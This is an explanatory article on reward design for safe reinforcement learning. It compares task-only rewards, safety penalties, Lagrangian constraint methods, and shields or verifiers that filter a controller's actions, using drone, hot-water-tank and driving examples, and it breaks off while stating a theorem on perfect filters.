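# Reward design for safe reinforcement learning: should safety terms be left out when a verifier enforces the constraints?

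## Rewards, safety terms and verifiers

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Engineers who use it on drones, cars or spacecraft can add safety terms to the reward, which lower the agent's score for unsafe behaviour. They can also add a verifier, a separate component that checks each action before it takes effect and blocks the unsafe ones. Some systems use both, and researchers disagree on whether the reward still needs safety terms once a verifier is running.

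Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, built a case in which the task and the constraints pull apart by design. They trained an agent to fly a simulated quadrotor drone once round a figure-eight in five seconds, and allowed it a space 5% smaller than the figure itself. At each of the 250 control steps the reward depended only on the distance between the drone's position $p$ and a moving reference point:

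$$r = \exp\left(-2\,\lVert p - p_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2\right)$$

The drone earns the maximum reward of 1 when it is exactly at the reference point, which lies out of bounds at the tips of the figure. The incentive to cross the boundary is weak, because the figure reaches 2 metres out in its longest direction and a drone that stops at the boundary, 10 centimetres short, still earns about 98% of the reward for that step. But nothing in the reward discourages crossing. A verifier can correct every command that would carry the drone over the boundary. Should training also penalize the agent for proposing such commands, or is the tracking reward enough?

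Deciding whether to leave out safety terms when a verifier enforces the constraints involves two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first is what the best policy would be under a verifier that never errs. The second is what policy an actual training run finds under a real verifier.

### Rewards and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) writes as $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states; for the drone, a state is a list of twelve numbers giving position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. $A$ is the set of actions, here the thrusts of the four rotors. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends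 only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi$ is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted by the factor $\gamma$, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs the policy produces. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

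A performance-only reward measures task performance and has no safety term. The drone's tracking reward is a clear example, but the distinction is often less clear. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained agents to dock one spacecraft with another. Their task reward gives +1 for docking and a small bonus for closing the distance, and subtracts 1 for drifting out of range, exceeding the limits on time or control, or crashing. They list two further terms separately as safety rewards, which penalize excess speed and interventions by the verifier. The crash penalty stays in every configuration, so the runs without punishment are performance-only in a loose sense.

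Training can also discourage unsafe behavior without a safety term in the reward. In the same group's pendulum task, an episode ends as soon as the pendulum tilts too far. The designers added a constant to keep the reward mostly positive, so an agent that breaks the limit loses the reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode.

### Three kinds of safety term

The simplest safety term is a violation penalty, charged when the agent actually breaks a constraint. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract a constant $\beta$:

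$$r^{\beta} = r - \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{violation}}$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{\text{violation}}$ equals 1 on a step with a violation and 0 otherwise. The agent learns of the danger only by running into it. Once a reliable verifier is on, this penalty falls silent, because no violation ever occurs to trigger it.

A correction penalty works where a violation penalty cannot. The training process charges it whenever the verifier has to change the agent's proposed action $a$ into a different executed action $\bar a$:

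$$r^{\alpha} = r - \alpha\,\lVert a - \bar a\rVert^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ scales the penalty. Because the formula squares the distance, a proposal twice as far from the safe action receives four times the penalty. Hamilton and colleagues use a flat penalty of 0.001 for each docking step on which the verifier intervenes, regardless of how far the proposal was from the safe action.

The remaining approach keeps safety out of the reward and in a separate account. A constrained Markov decision process has a second signal, the cost $c(s,a)$, written $c_t$ for step $t$, and a budget $d$:

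$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right] \le d$$

Algorithms commonly solve this by turning the cost back into a penalty. They train on $r - \lambda c$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when the cost is below the budget. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, $\lambda$ acts as the penalty for violating the constraint. The designer sets the budget according to how much unsafe behaviour to tolerate, and the algorithm finds $\lambda$.

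However, the budget applies to an average. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per run, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred satisfies the constraint, ignoring discounting. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects to this formulation because it can permit rare catastrophes. Some limits can't be averaged, because a single excessive torque can ruin a robot's joint. Engineers often use a verifier for constraints that must hold at every step.

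### How a verifier works

A verifier is a function $\varphi(s,a)$ that returns 1 if it can confirm that action $a$ is safe in state $s$, and 0 otherwise. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires that a verifier never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject a safe one. A safety filter combines a verifier with a rule that replaces rejected actions with safe ones. A shield is a safety filter built from a logical specification.

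Checking whether an action immediately breaks a constraint is not enough, because an action can look harmless and still lead to a state from which no later action avoids failure (*Human-AI Safety*, 2024). *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open, and leaves at 0 to 1 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent controls the valve, and its task is to save heating energy, but it is not told how energy use depends on the water level.

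Suppose the level is 97 litres and the agent proposes to open the valve. A verifier that checked only one second ahead would find at most 99 litres and approve. But the valve must then stay open for two more seconds, and the level can reach 103. The shield must therefore allow for the worst case over all three seconds, six litres in and nothing out, so it forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Likewise, the tank can lose three litres before a closed valve may open again, so when the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

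An algorithm can compute these numbers. The shield's designers describe the tank and the rules as a game in which the environment picks the worst possible inflow and outflow. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain the usual way to solve such a game. The algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, adding every state from which the environment can force the system into an unsafe state whatever the agent does. It stops when it finds no more. The shield then permits exactly those actions that keep the system in the remaining states. The tank game has 602 states, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for it in less than a second. The calculation does not include the heater's energy use.

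The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. If the real inflow could reach 3 litres per second, the shield would still approve opening the valve at 93, which could bring the level to 102. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that filters on machines must finish each check before the control deadline, work from fresh estimates of the state, and have a feasible alternative ready. For cases where every action carries some risk, Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that block any action whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

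Filters also differ in how much they block. A permissive filter blocks few safe actions. Oh and colleagues define the limiting case, a perfect filter, as one that ensures the executed action is always safe and leaves every safe proposed action unchanged. "Safe" has the same forward-looking sense as in the tank example, so a perfect filter blocks every action that could lead to failure and no others.

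### Three ways to intervene

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters by how they handle an unsafe action. In action replacement, the filter executes a random safe action or a prepared fallback action instead. Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum filter, for example, simulates the proposed action for one step, then a simple backup controller for up to 100 steps. If any simulated state breaks the limit, the backup controller takes over immediately. A fallback may be the only workable option in fast or complicated situations, where computing the full set of safe actions takes too long.

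Action projection stays as close to the agent's proposal as possible. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

$$\bar a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \lVert a - \hat a\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s,\hat a) = 1$$

The drone's filter is of this type. It requires a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for thrusts but not for actions like "open" and "closed". The filter moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so during training the agent tries actions on that edge far more often than it would by following its policy alone.

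Action masking removes the unsafe choices before the agent picks one. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the verifier rules out the first, the agent chooses between the other two with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. This is easy with a short list of actions, since the verifier can test each one, but harder with continuous actions, because the verifier must describe the whole safe set in advance. A masked agent cannot propose an unsafe action, so there is nothing to correct and the distance $\lVert a - \bar a\rVert$ has no meaning. Krasowski and colleagues note that penalties used with masking depend instead on how much the mask reduces the agent's choice of actions, or on a safety component in the reward.

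### Four training set-ups

Most of the evidence concerns four ways of combining rewards and filters. The table gives the names that two of the main experimental papers use for them. "Run time assurance" (RTA) is the aerospace term for a safety filter.

| Set-up | Reward in training | Filter in training | Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Hamilton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Performance only | Off; added at deployment | Standard, β = 0 | Baseline |
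| B | Performance only | On | Filtering actions | RTA no punishment |
| C | Task minus correction penalty | On | Filtering actions and penalising corrections | RTA punishment |
| D | Task minus violation penalty | Off | Standard, β > 0 | Baseline punishment |

Set-ups A and D let the agent break constraints while it learns, so they suit only simulators or tasks where failure does little harm. B and C can run on real machines if the filter is sound. Comparing B with C isolates the effect of the correction penalty, and comparing A with B isolates the effect of training behind the filter.

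Such comparisons often measure the intervention rate, which is the share of steps on which the filter changes the agent's action. They also often measure reliance on the verifier, which is how much the agent's safety depends on the verifier catching its unsafe proposals. Switching the verifier off tests this reliance directly. Hamilton and colleagues call an agent dependent if its return and success rate then drop significantly.

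### What the learner records

In set-ups B and C, the learner improves the policy from stored records, each holding a state, an action, the resulting reward and usually the next state. These set-ups don't specify which action goes into the record when the filter changes the agent's action. For example, with the tank at 95 litres, the agent proposes to open the valve, the shield keeps it closed, and the environment returns a reward $r$ for the closed valve. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four possibilities.

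| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Open | $r$ |
| Penalised | Open | $r$ minus a penalty |
| Safe-action | Closed | $r$ |
| Combined | Open, and separately closed | $r$ minus a penalty for "open"; $r$ for "closed" |

In the naive record, the filter is part of the world, so choosing "open" in this state has the consequences of a closed valve. The safe-action record describes what physically happened but gives the learner no information about the rejected proposal. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the executed action, so that the filter does not confuse the link between actions and rewards.

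The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation, improve a policy using actions that policy chose, but a safe-action record contains an action it did not choose. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions from any source. Set-up B therefore covers at least two procedures, one with naive records and one with safe-action records, so two papers that report "training with a filter" may have tested different things.

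### Two positions

Some researchers argue that the reward should measure the task and leave safety to the verifier. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that a shield doesn't require changing the reward, because the agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them with safe ones. They accept that the shield must therefore stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues add that the agent doesn't need to learn what the shield enforces, so the reward can be simpler and learning may be faster. The designer also doesn't have to choose a penalty weight, which would change the goal the agent optimises. Oh and colleagues make the strongest version of the argument by proving that, with a perfect filter, a performance-only reward is enough to reach the return of the best safe policy.

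The other position is to keep safety terms in training even with the filter on. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, describe a problem called action aliasing. Projection turns many different unsafe proposals into the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward and the learner cannot tell a slightly unsafe proposal from a very unsafe one. A correction penalty restores the difference. Hamilton and colleagues penalise interventions so that the agent learns the right action without the filter's help. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that an agent trained behind a filter may perform badly without it. They assume that the filter stays on permanently, but still penalise corrections, because an agent that the filter repeatedly has to correct flies jerkily and tracks its path less well. Krasowski and colleagues report that a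 penalty improved training in their benchmarks.

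## How safety and performance objectives conflict in training

The idea of leaving safety terms out of the reward comes from problems with including them. Without a verifier, an agent learns to avoid danger only through penalties or costs, which compete with the rewards for doing the task. The designer has to decide how much a failure should count, and the agent has to estimate the consequences of events it rarely encounters.

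### The price of a rare crash

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that gains 10 units of reward per trip but ends in a crash with probability 0.001. If the reward charges $C$ for a crash, the shortcut changes the expected return of a trip by

$$10 - 0.001\,C$$

For any crash penalty under 10,000, the expected net gain from the shortcut is positive, so the best policy takes it and crashes about once in a thousand trips. An agent that does this has optimised its reward correctly, but the designer set the penalty too low.

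At a penalty of 20,000, the shortcut loses 10 units per trip on average, and the long way round becomes the right choice. But the agent has to learn this from experience, and the shortcut earns 10 on 999 trips out of 1,000 and loses 19,990 on the other one. The standard deviation per trip is about 632, more than sixty times the expected loss. After 1,000 trips there is a 37% chance that no crash has happened, in which case the shortcut looks like a steady gain. It takes about 4,000 trips for the standard error of the average to fall to the size of the expected loss, and about 16,000 for it to fall to half that size.

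A larger penalty helps less than one might expect, because it increases the noise along with the loss. If the crash probability is $p$ and the penalty is $k$ times its break-even value, the number of trips needed to put the loss $z$ standard errors from zero is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{p}\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^2$$

With $z = 2$ and $k = 2$, this gives the 16,000 trips above. However large the penalty, the number never falls below 4,000 trips. The gain from the shortcut no longer appears in the formula, and the number depends mostly on how rare crashes are. At one crash in a million trips, the minimum is four million trips.

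Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, made the general argument for self-driving cars. They consider drives whose return $R$ lies between −1 and 1, except that an accident, with probability $p$, gives a return of $-r$. Accidents then lower the expected return by $pr$. If that is negligible, the learner may settle on a reckless policy that completes more overtaking manoeuvres. To hold accidents to a probability of $p$, the designer must therefore make $r$ much larger than $1/p$. But the variance of the return is then approximately

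$$\mathrm{Var}[R] \approx p\,r^2$$

which is larger than $r$ itself. For a target of one accident in a billion drives, both the penalty and the variance exceed a billion, and the learner needs about a billion drives on average to see a single accident. The usual remedy for noisy gradients is to subtract a baseline from the return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it here because the estimate of the baseline would be just as noisy.

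They conclude that hard constraints belong outside the learning system, so they split the driving policy in two. A learned part chooses "desires", such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and whether to give way to each nearby car. A non-learned planner then looks for the trajectory that best fits these desires while obeying fixed rules against leaving the road or coming too close to another vehicle's predicted path. The reward affects only the learned part. They tested this on a double merge, in which cars enter from both sides and many must cross over. The test ran on proprietary software, and they call it a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, so the paper's main support is its mathematical argument.

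The minimum of $1/p$ drives applies to a learner that trains on drives as they naturally occur and learns about danger only from accidents. A designer can get below this minimum by starting simulated episodes seconds before a likely collision, or by penalising near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Both methods require the designer to know in advance which situations are dangerous. Penalising near misses also makes the agent optimise something that is only correlated with what the designer cares about.

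### How designers set the price in practice

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined the rewards in 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. At least 13 of the 19 rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Such terms can make driving less safe. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

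The simplest test compares a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Nine of the ten reward functions contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

A second test asks how much risk a reward accepts. It looks for the success probability $q$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

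$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

If a reward function gives 0 for staying parked, 100 for arriving and −900 for a crash, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of arriving is $q = 0.9$, or nine successful trips for every crash. If a trip is one kilometre long and crashes happen halfway, driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car covers more than 9.5 kilometres per crash.

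Knox and colleagues compared the nine published rewards with the records of American drivers. They set a very low bar, the estimated crash rate of a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often would have been acceptable. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine papers presented its task as a racing video game, but neither caveat comes close to explaining a gap that large.

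Part of the explanation is how people choose the weights. Eight research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained agent behaved acceptably. This favours low crash penalties, because a high one can stop the agent from learning to drive at all. If an agent crashes on one trip in ten early in training, a penalty of 20,000 lowers its average reward by 2,000 per trip, so it maximises its reward by staying parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

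Their survey shows that experienced researchers regularly choose the weight of the crash penalty badly, but not that the penalty should be removed. Without it, an agent that crashed halfway would lose only the reward for the progress it had yet to make, and more reward functions would presumably fail the first test. A verifier that reliably blocks crashes makes the choice of weight much less important, because the agent can no longer trade a crash for progress.

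### When the two gradients conflict

Safety terms can also interfere with learning when failures are common. Training adjusts a neural network policy's parameters in small steps. Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the return, the direction in parameter space that raises the return fastest, and let $g_s$ be the direction that lowers the safety cost fastest. A small step along either direction improves both objectives if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, but worsens the other objective if the angle is more than 90 degrees. Researchers call the second case gradient conflict. For example, a car that learns to brake later saves time but has less distance in which to stop.

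Training on the task reward minus $\beta$ times the cost moves the policy along the weighted sum $g_r + \beta g_s$. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, worked out when such a sum improves both objectives under conflict. In terms of the penalty weight $\beta$, their condition is

$$\frac{c}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2} < \beta < \frac{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}{c}, \qquad c = -\,g_r \cdot g_s$$

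In a policy with only two parameters, the reward gradient might be $g_r = (1, 0)$ and the safety gradient $g_s = (-0.8, 0.6)$. The angle between them is about 143 degrees, and any weight on the safety term between 0.8 and 1.25 improves both objectives. If the agent later discovers a more profitable manoeuvre and $g_r$ grows to $(3, 0)$, the weight has to lie between 2.4 and 3.75. A weight fixed at 1 would work at first, but after this change every step would make the policy less safe. As the angle approaches 180 degrees, the range of suitable weights shrinks to nothing.

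Gradient-manipulation methods change the directions themselves. The method of Gu, Sel and colleagues (2024), in *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_r^{+} = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert^2}\,g_s, \qquad g_s^{+} = g_s - \frac{g_s \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

In the second situation above, this gives $g_r^{+} = (1.08, 1.44)$ and $g_s^{+} = (0, 0.6)$. Their average, $(0.54, 1.02)$, improves both return and safety. When the original gradients don't conflict, the method averages them directly. It also uses a band around the cost limit. It optimises only safety when the cost is above the band, only the task when the cost is below it, and both when the cost is inside it.

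Gu and colleagues tested the method, called PCRPO, on simulated robots that incur a cost for every step above a speed limit. It stayed within the limit on a one-legged hopper and earned more reward than three established algorithms, two of which struggled to stay safe. It also stayed safe on a four-legged robot, where it earned comparable reward.

Later methods differ mainly in when they let one objective give way. A step that worsens safety can be acceptable when the policy is well inside its limit, so *KFCPO* (2025) favours the reward there and gives the cost more influence as the policy approaches the limit. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) resolves the conflict earlier, while the agent is choosing which actions to explore. Hao and colleagues project the gradients as Gu and colleagues do, but weight the results so that a long gradient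 can't dominate a short one. They prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, every update made under conflict raises the return and lowers the risk.

The proof describes an ideal case, because real training uses noisy estimates of the gradients. No method can improve both objectives when their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. When the directions are nearly opposite, Hao and colleagues' algorithm follows only the safety gradient. Sometimes the conflict lies in the task itself, because arriving sooner means passing closer to the obstacle. A filter leaves that trade-off in place, but its designer settles it in advance by fixing which actions are safe. With a performance-only reward, the learner then has a single gradient to follow.

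### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

The Lagrangian methods for constrained Markov decision processes adjust the penalty weight during training. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy $\pi_k$, measures its average cost $J_c(\pi_k)$, and compares this with the budget $d$ to update the multiplier,

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the speed of adjustment. It then improves the policy with the new multiplier and starts again.

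The multiplier tends to lag behind the cost. Suppose the budget is 25, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and five successive policies have costs of 45, 45, 40, 30 and 20. Starting from zero, the multiplier rises to 0.20, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, then falls to 0.55. It peaks after the fourth policy, when the cost is already close to the budget, and is barely lower after the fifth, when the cost is well below it. The cost therefore keeps falling after it has met the budget. As the multiplier slowly falls, the agent takes more risks and the cost rises above the budget again.

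Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control, and a badly tuned integral controller lags a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in a training run in which cost and multiplier oscillated throughout. They added two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current violation and one that responds to how fast the cost is changing. The proportional term reacts immediately to a cost of 45 and disappears as soon as the cost is back at 25. With both terms added, the oscillations in that run largely died down.

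Newer methods reduce constraint violations but do not eliminate them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, measured how often the cost constraint was broken during training on two simulated driving tasks, using four learning algorithms. The rate was 55% to 81% with the classical multiplier and 45% to 73% with Stooke and colleagues' 2020 version. Zhang and colleagues' own controller, which compensates for the estimated disturbance from the changing policy and gradually tightens the budget, lowered it to 29% to 71%. Violations during training may not matter in a simulator, but finished policies can also break the constraint. On a simulated swimming robot, they did so 28% to 38% of the time with Stooke and colleagues' method and 12% to 14% with Zhang and colleagues' controller.

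Some researchers use a separate multiplier for every state, so that the penalty can be high near a cliff and low elsewhere. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), computing these multipliers with a neural network worsens the oscillation unless the training method corrects for it.

Even a perfectly stable multiplier would permit rare failures, because the budget applies to an average. When the constraint binds, the best policy uses the whole budget. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves this for problems with finitely many states and actions, assuming that every policy with the highest unconstrained return is over budget. If a safe policy had some budget left, mixing in a little of an unconstrained optimal policy would raise its return while keeping it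 within budget, so the original policy could not have been optimal.

Suppose each crash by the delivery robot has a cost of 1, and the budget is 0.0005 crashes per trip. The shortcut's risk is twice that, so if the long way is free of crashes, the best policy takes the shortcut on a random half of its trips. Fan and colleagues' algorithm is designed to seek this optimum, so if a policy is safer than the budget requires, the algorithm raises the policy's cost towards the limit.

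Rare crashes are also a problem for the multiplier. Suppose the robot always takes the shortcut and the algorithm measures the crash rate over batches of 100 trips. About 90% of the batches contain no crash, so the measured rate is zero and the algorithm lowers the multiplier. Most of the others contain one crash, which puts the measured rate at twenty times the allowed rate. The algorithm has the same sparse information as it would with a fixed penalty, but must use it to adjust the multiplier as well as the policy.

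### The benchmark record

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The algorithms they compared included constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and others had published two years earlier. CPO tries to keep every update within the constraint, which requires a time-consuming search at each step. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. The finding is somewhat more credible because one of CPO's own designers helped to produce it. Lagrangian versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) became a standard baseline.

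In *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022) ran three constrained baselines on Safety Gym tasks, including CPO and a Lagrangian PPO, with ten random seeds each. The baselines did not reliably satisfy the constraints, and their returns were low because the constraints had discouraged the agents from exploring.

Hao and colleagues (November 2026) compared methods on four navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor benchmark. Each cell in the table gives the constraint violation rate and then the return, both averaged over five seeds and the last tenth of training. CCPO is their method, and FRI learns the region from which the agent can remain safe.

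| Method | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2% / 22.4 | 46.9% / 12.7 | 4.8% / 25.7 | 26.1% / 17.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 46.5% / 19.3 | 48.5% / 25.8 | 3.3% / 21.9 | 17.6% / 3.3 |
| PCRPO | 42.8% / 22.0 | 11.9% / 24.9 | 16.8% / 8.8 | 6.6% / 15.2 |
| FRI | 4.8% / 18.1 | 6.6% / 30.7 | 8.3% / 10.1 | 83.6% / 25.9 |
| CCPO | 4.9% / 23.7 | 0.5% / 28.6 | 0.3% / 25.1 | 4.5% / 13.9 |

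The newest method improves greatly on the older ones and gives up little return for its safety on most of these tasks. The conflict is clear on RacecarGoal, where the policy with the highest return violates the constraints most. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, because CPO and PPO-Lagrangian aim to keep an average cost within a budget, and a policy can do that while having many bad episodes.

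PCRPO, which kept its robots safe in Gu and colleagues' tests, had a violation rate of nearly 43% on PointGoal. Methods often do best in the papers that introduce them, and CCPO has the same advantage here. Even CCPO's lowest violation rate, 0.3%, is far too high for failures that must never happen.

A simpler test in the same paper makes the errors easier to interpret, because it has only two state variables and known physics, and the researchers can calculate the best solution exactly. A car approaches a fixed obstacle and has to stop in time without braking more than necessary. From 15 starting positions, CCPO always stopped in time, with an objective value about 1% worse than the optimum. CPO also always stopped in time, but its safety terms made it far too cautious, and its objective value was 39% worse than the optimum. PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained methods failed to stop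 in time from at least one position, despite their safety terms.

### The case for safety terms

Safety terms remain popular because they require little from the designer. Constrained training needs only a signal that indicates when harm occurs. By contrast, the shield for the hot-water tank needed limits on the inflow and outflow, and a shield for a car in traffic would need limits on what other drivers might do. Gu and colleagues point out that methods from control theory tend to need a model of the system, and that formal methods need outside knowledge of which states and actions are safe.

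Stooke and colleagues note that some kinds of harm, such as wear on a robot's parts or its surroundings, may be impossible to limit by banning particular actions or states. The robot then has to learn what causes the damage. A budget on average cost suits this case well because wear accumulates slowly and no single step is catastrophic.

Training with safety terms can also teach the agent which states are unsafe. In the braking test, CCPO learned to predict future collisions from its own experience, without being given the formula for stopping distance. The boundary it learned between safe and unsafe states followed the true one over most of the range. The larger errors were in states it had seldom visited, which is a serious weakness if those are the states it encounters in an emergency.

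Marchesini and colleagues' algorithm stores the unsafe states that the agent has visited and creates altered copies of the policy that behave differently near them. A copy can replace the original only if it earns at least as much reward without a higher safety cost. The resulting agents earned returns close to those of unconstrained training, with safety costs comparable to those of constrained methods. The search relies on a simulator, where visiting unsafe states does no harm.

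Knox and colleagues also warn, more generally, that a reward which leaves out an outcome makes the agent indifferent to it. This indifference is harmless for the constraints that a verifier enforces, but not for hazards that the verifier's designers never considered, such as a driving style that is legal and collision-free but makes passengers ill. A safety term can cover such a hazard if people can recognise the harm when it happens, even if they could not have specified in advance which actions would cause it.

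## The proof that a performance-only reward can suffice

An agent behind a verifier earns reward only through the actions the verifier lets it execute. The proof that a performance-only reward can be enough in this setting builds on that fact. How far the proof applies in practice depends on its assumptions.

### Treating the shield as part of the environment

The proof builds on 2017 work by Alshiekh and colleagues, whose shield does not change the reward. In some earlier research, by contrast, human teachers guided learning agents by adjusting the reward before the agents received it.

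Proofs that a learning algorithm converges usually assume a Markov decision process. To keep this assumption valid when a shield replaces unsafe actions, Alshiekh and colleagues count the shield as part of the environment. They pair every state of the environment with every state of the shield, and in the combined process an unsafe choice has the consequences of the safe action that replaces it. The combined process is itself a Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes also converges with the shield in place.

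One of the argument's two conditions is that the learner can observe the state of the shield. In the hot-water tank, the valve must keep each setting for three seconds, so the shield counts the seconds since the last switch. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres and the valve is open. Proposing "close" shuts the valve if it opened five seconds ago, but has no effect if it opened one second ago. A learner that observes only the water level and the valve would see the same action have different results in what looks like the same state. Adding the count to its observations solves this. The learner needs no extra information if the rule concerns only the current state, such as a ban on entering an area, and that state also determines what the shield will do.

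The other condition is that the rule for replacing actions stays fixed. A shield may choose at random among the safe actions, with probabilities that depend on the state, but those probabilities must not change over time. If engineers keep revising the shield during training, they change the environment the agent is adapting to.

Convergence alone does not guarantee a good policy, because if a shield blocks too much, even the best permitted policy can be poor. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks no more than its model of the environment requires. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the model and in which the action could lead to a violation, whatever the agent did next. But the real environment may be less dangerous than the model allows. The tank's shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because its model allows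 an inflow of up to 2 litres per second. If the real inflow never exceeded 1.5, opening the valve at 94 litres would be safe, but the shield would still block it.

### The perfect filter

Oh and colleagues compare the return under a filter with the return of the best safe policy. Their failure set $\mathcal{F}$ contains every state that must never occur, such as a collision. They define $\Omega^*$ as the largest set of states outside $\mathcal{F}$ in which some policy can stay forever with certainty. A car heading for a wall has not failed yet, but it is outside $\Omega^*$ if its brakes can no longer stop it in time.

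From any state outside $\Omega^*$, every policy has some chance of failing. If a policy could stay safe with certainty from such a state, that state and all the states the policy could reach from it would form a set in which the policy remains safe forever. Adding these states to $\Omega^*$ would give a larger safe set, but $\Omega^*$ is by definition the largest.

An action is therefore safe if every state it could lead to is in $\Omega^*$:

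$$A_{\text{safe}}(s) = \{a \in A : \text{every possible next state lies in } \Omega^*\}$$

Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$. The earlier definition of a perfect filter then becomes, for every state $s$ in $\Omega^*$,

$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a \in A, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

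The definition does not specify which safe action replaces an unsafe one, so the same process can have many perfect filters with different fallback actions.

The filtered process is the original process with the filter applied to each action the agent proposes. When the agent proposes $a$ in state $s$, it receives the reward $r(s,\phi(s,a))$, and the next state follows from the executed action $\phi(s,a)$.

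### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes three claims about training and deploying an agent behind a perfect filter.

1. The system stays in $\Omega^*$ throughout training, whatever the agent proposes.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with discounting and bounded rewards also converges on the filtered process.
3. If a policy's return in the filtered process is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then executing it through the same filter is safe and gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's return in the original process.

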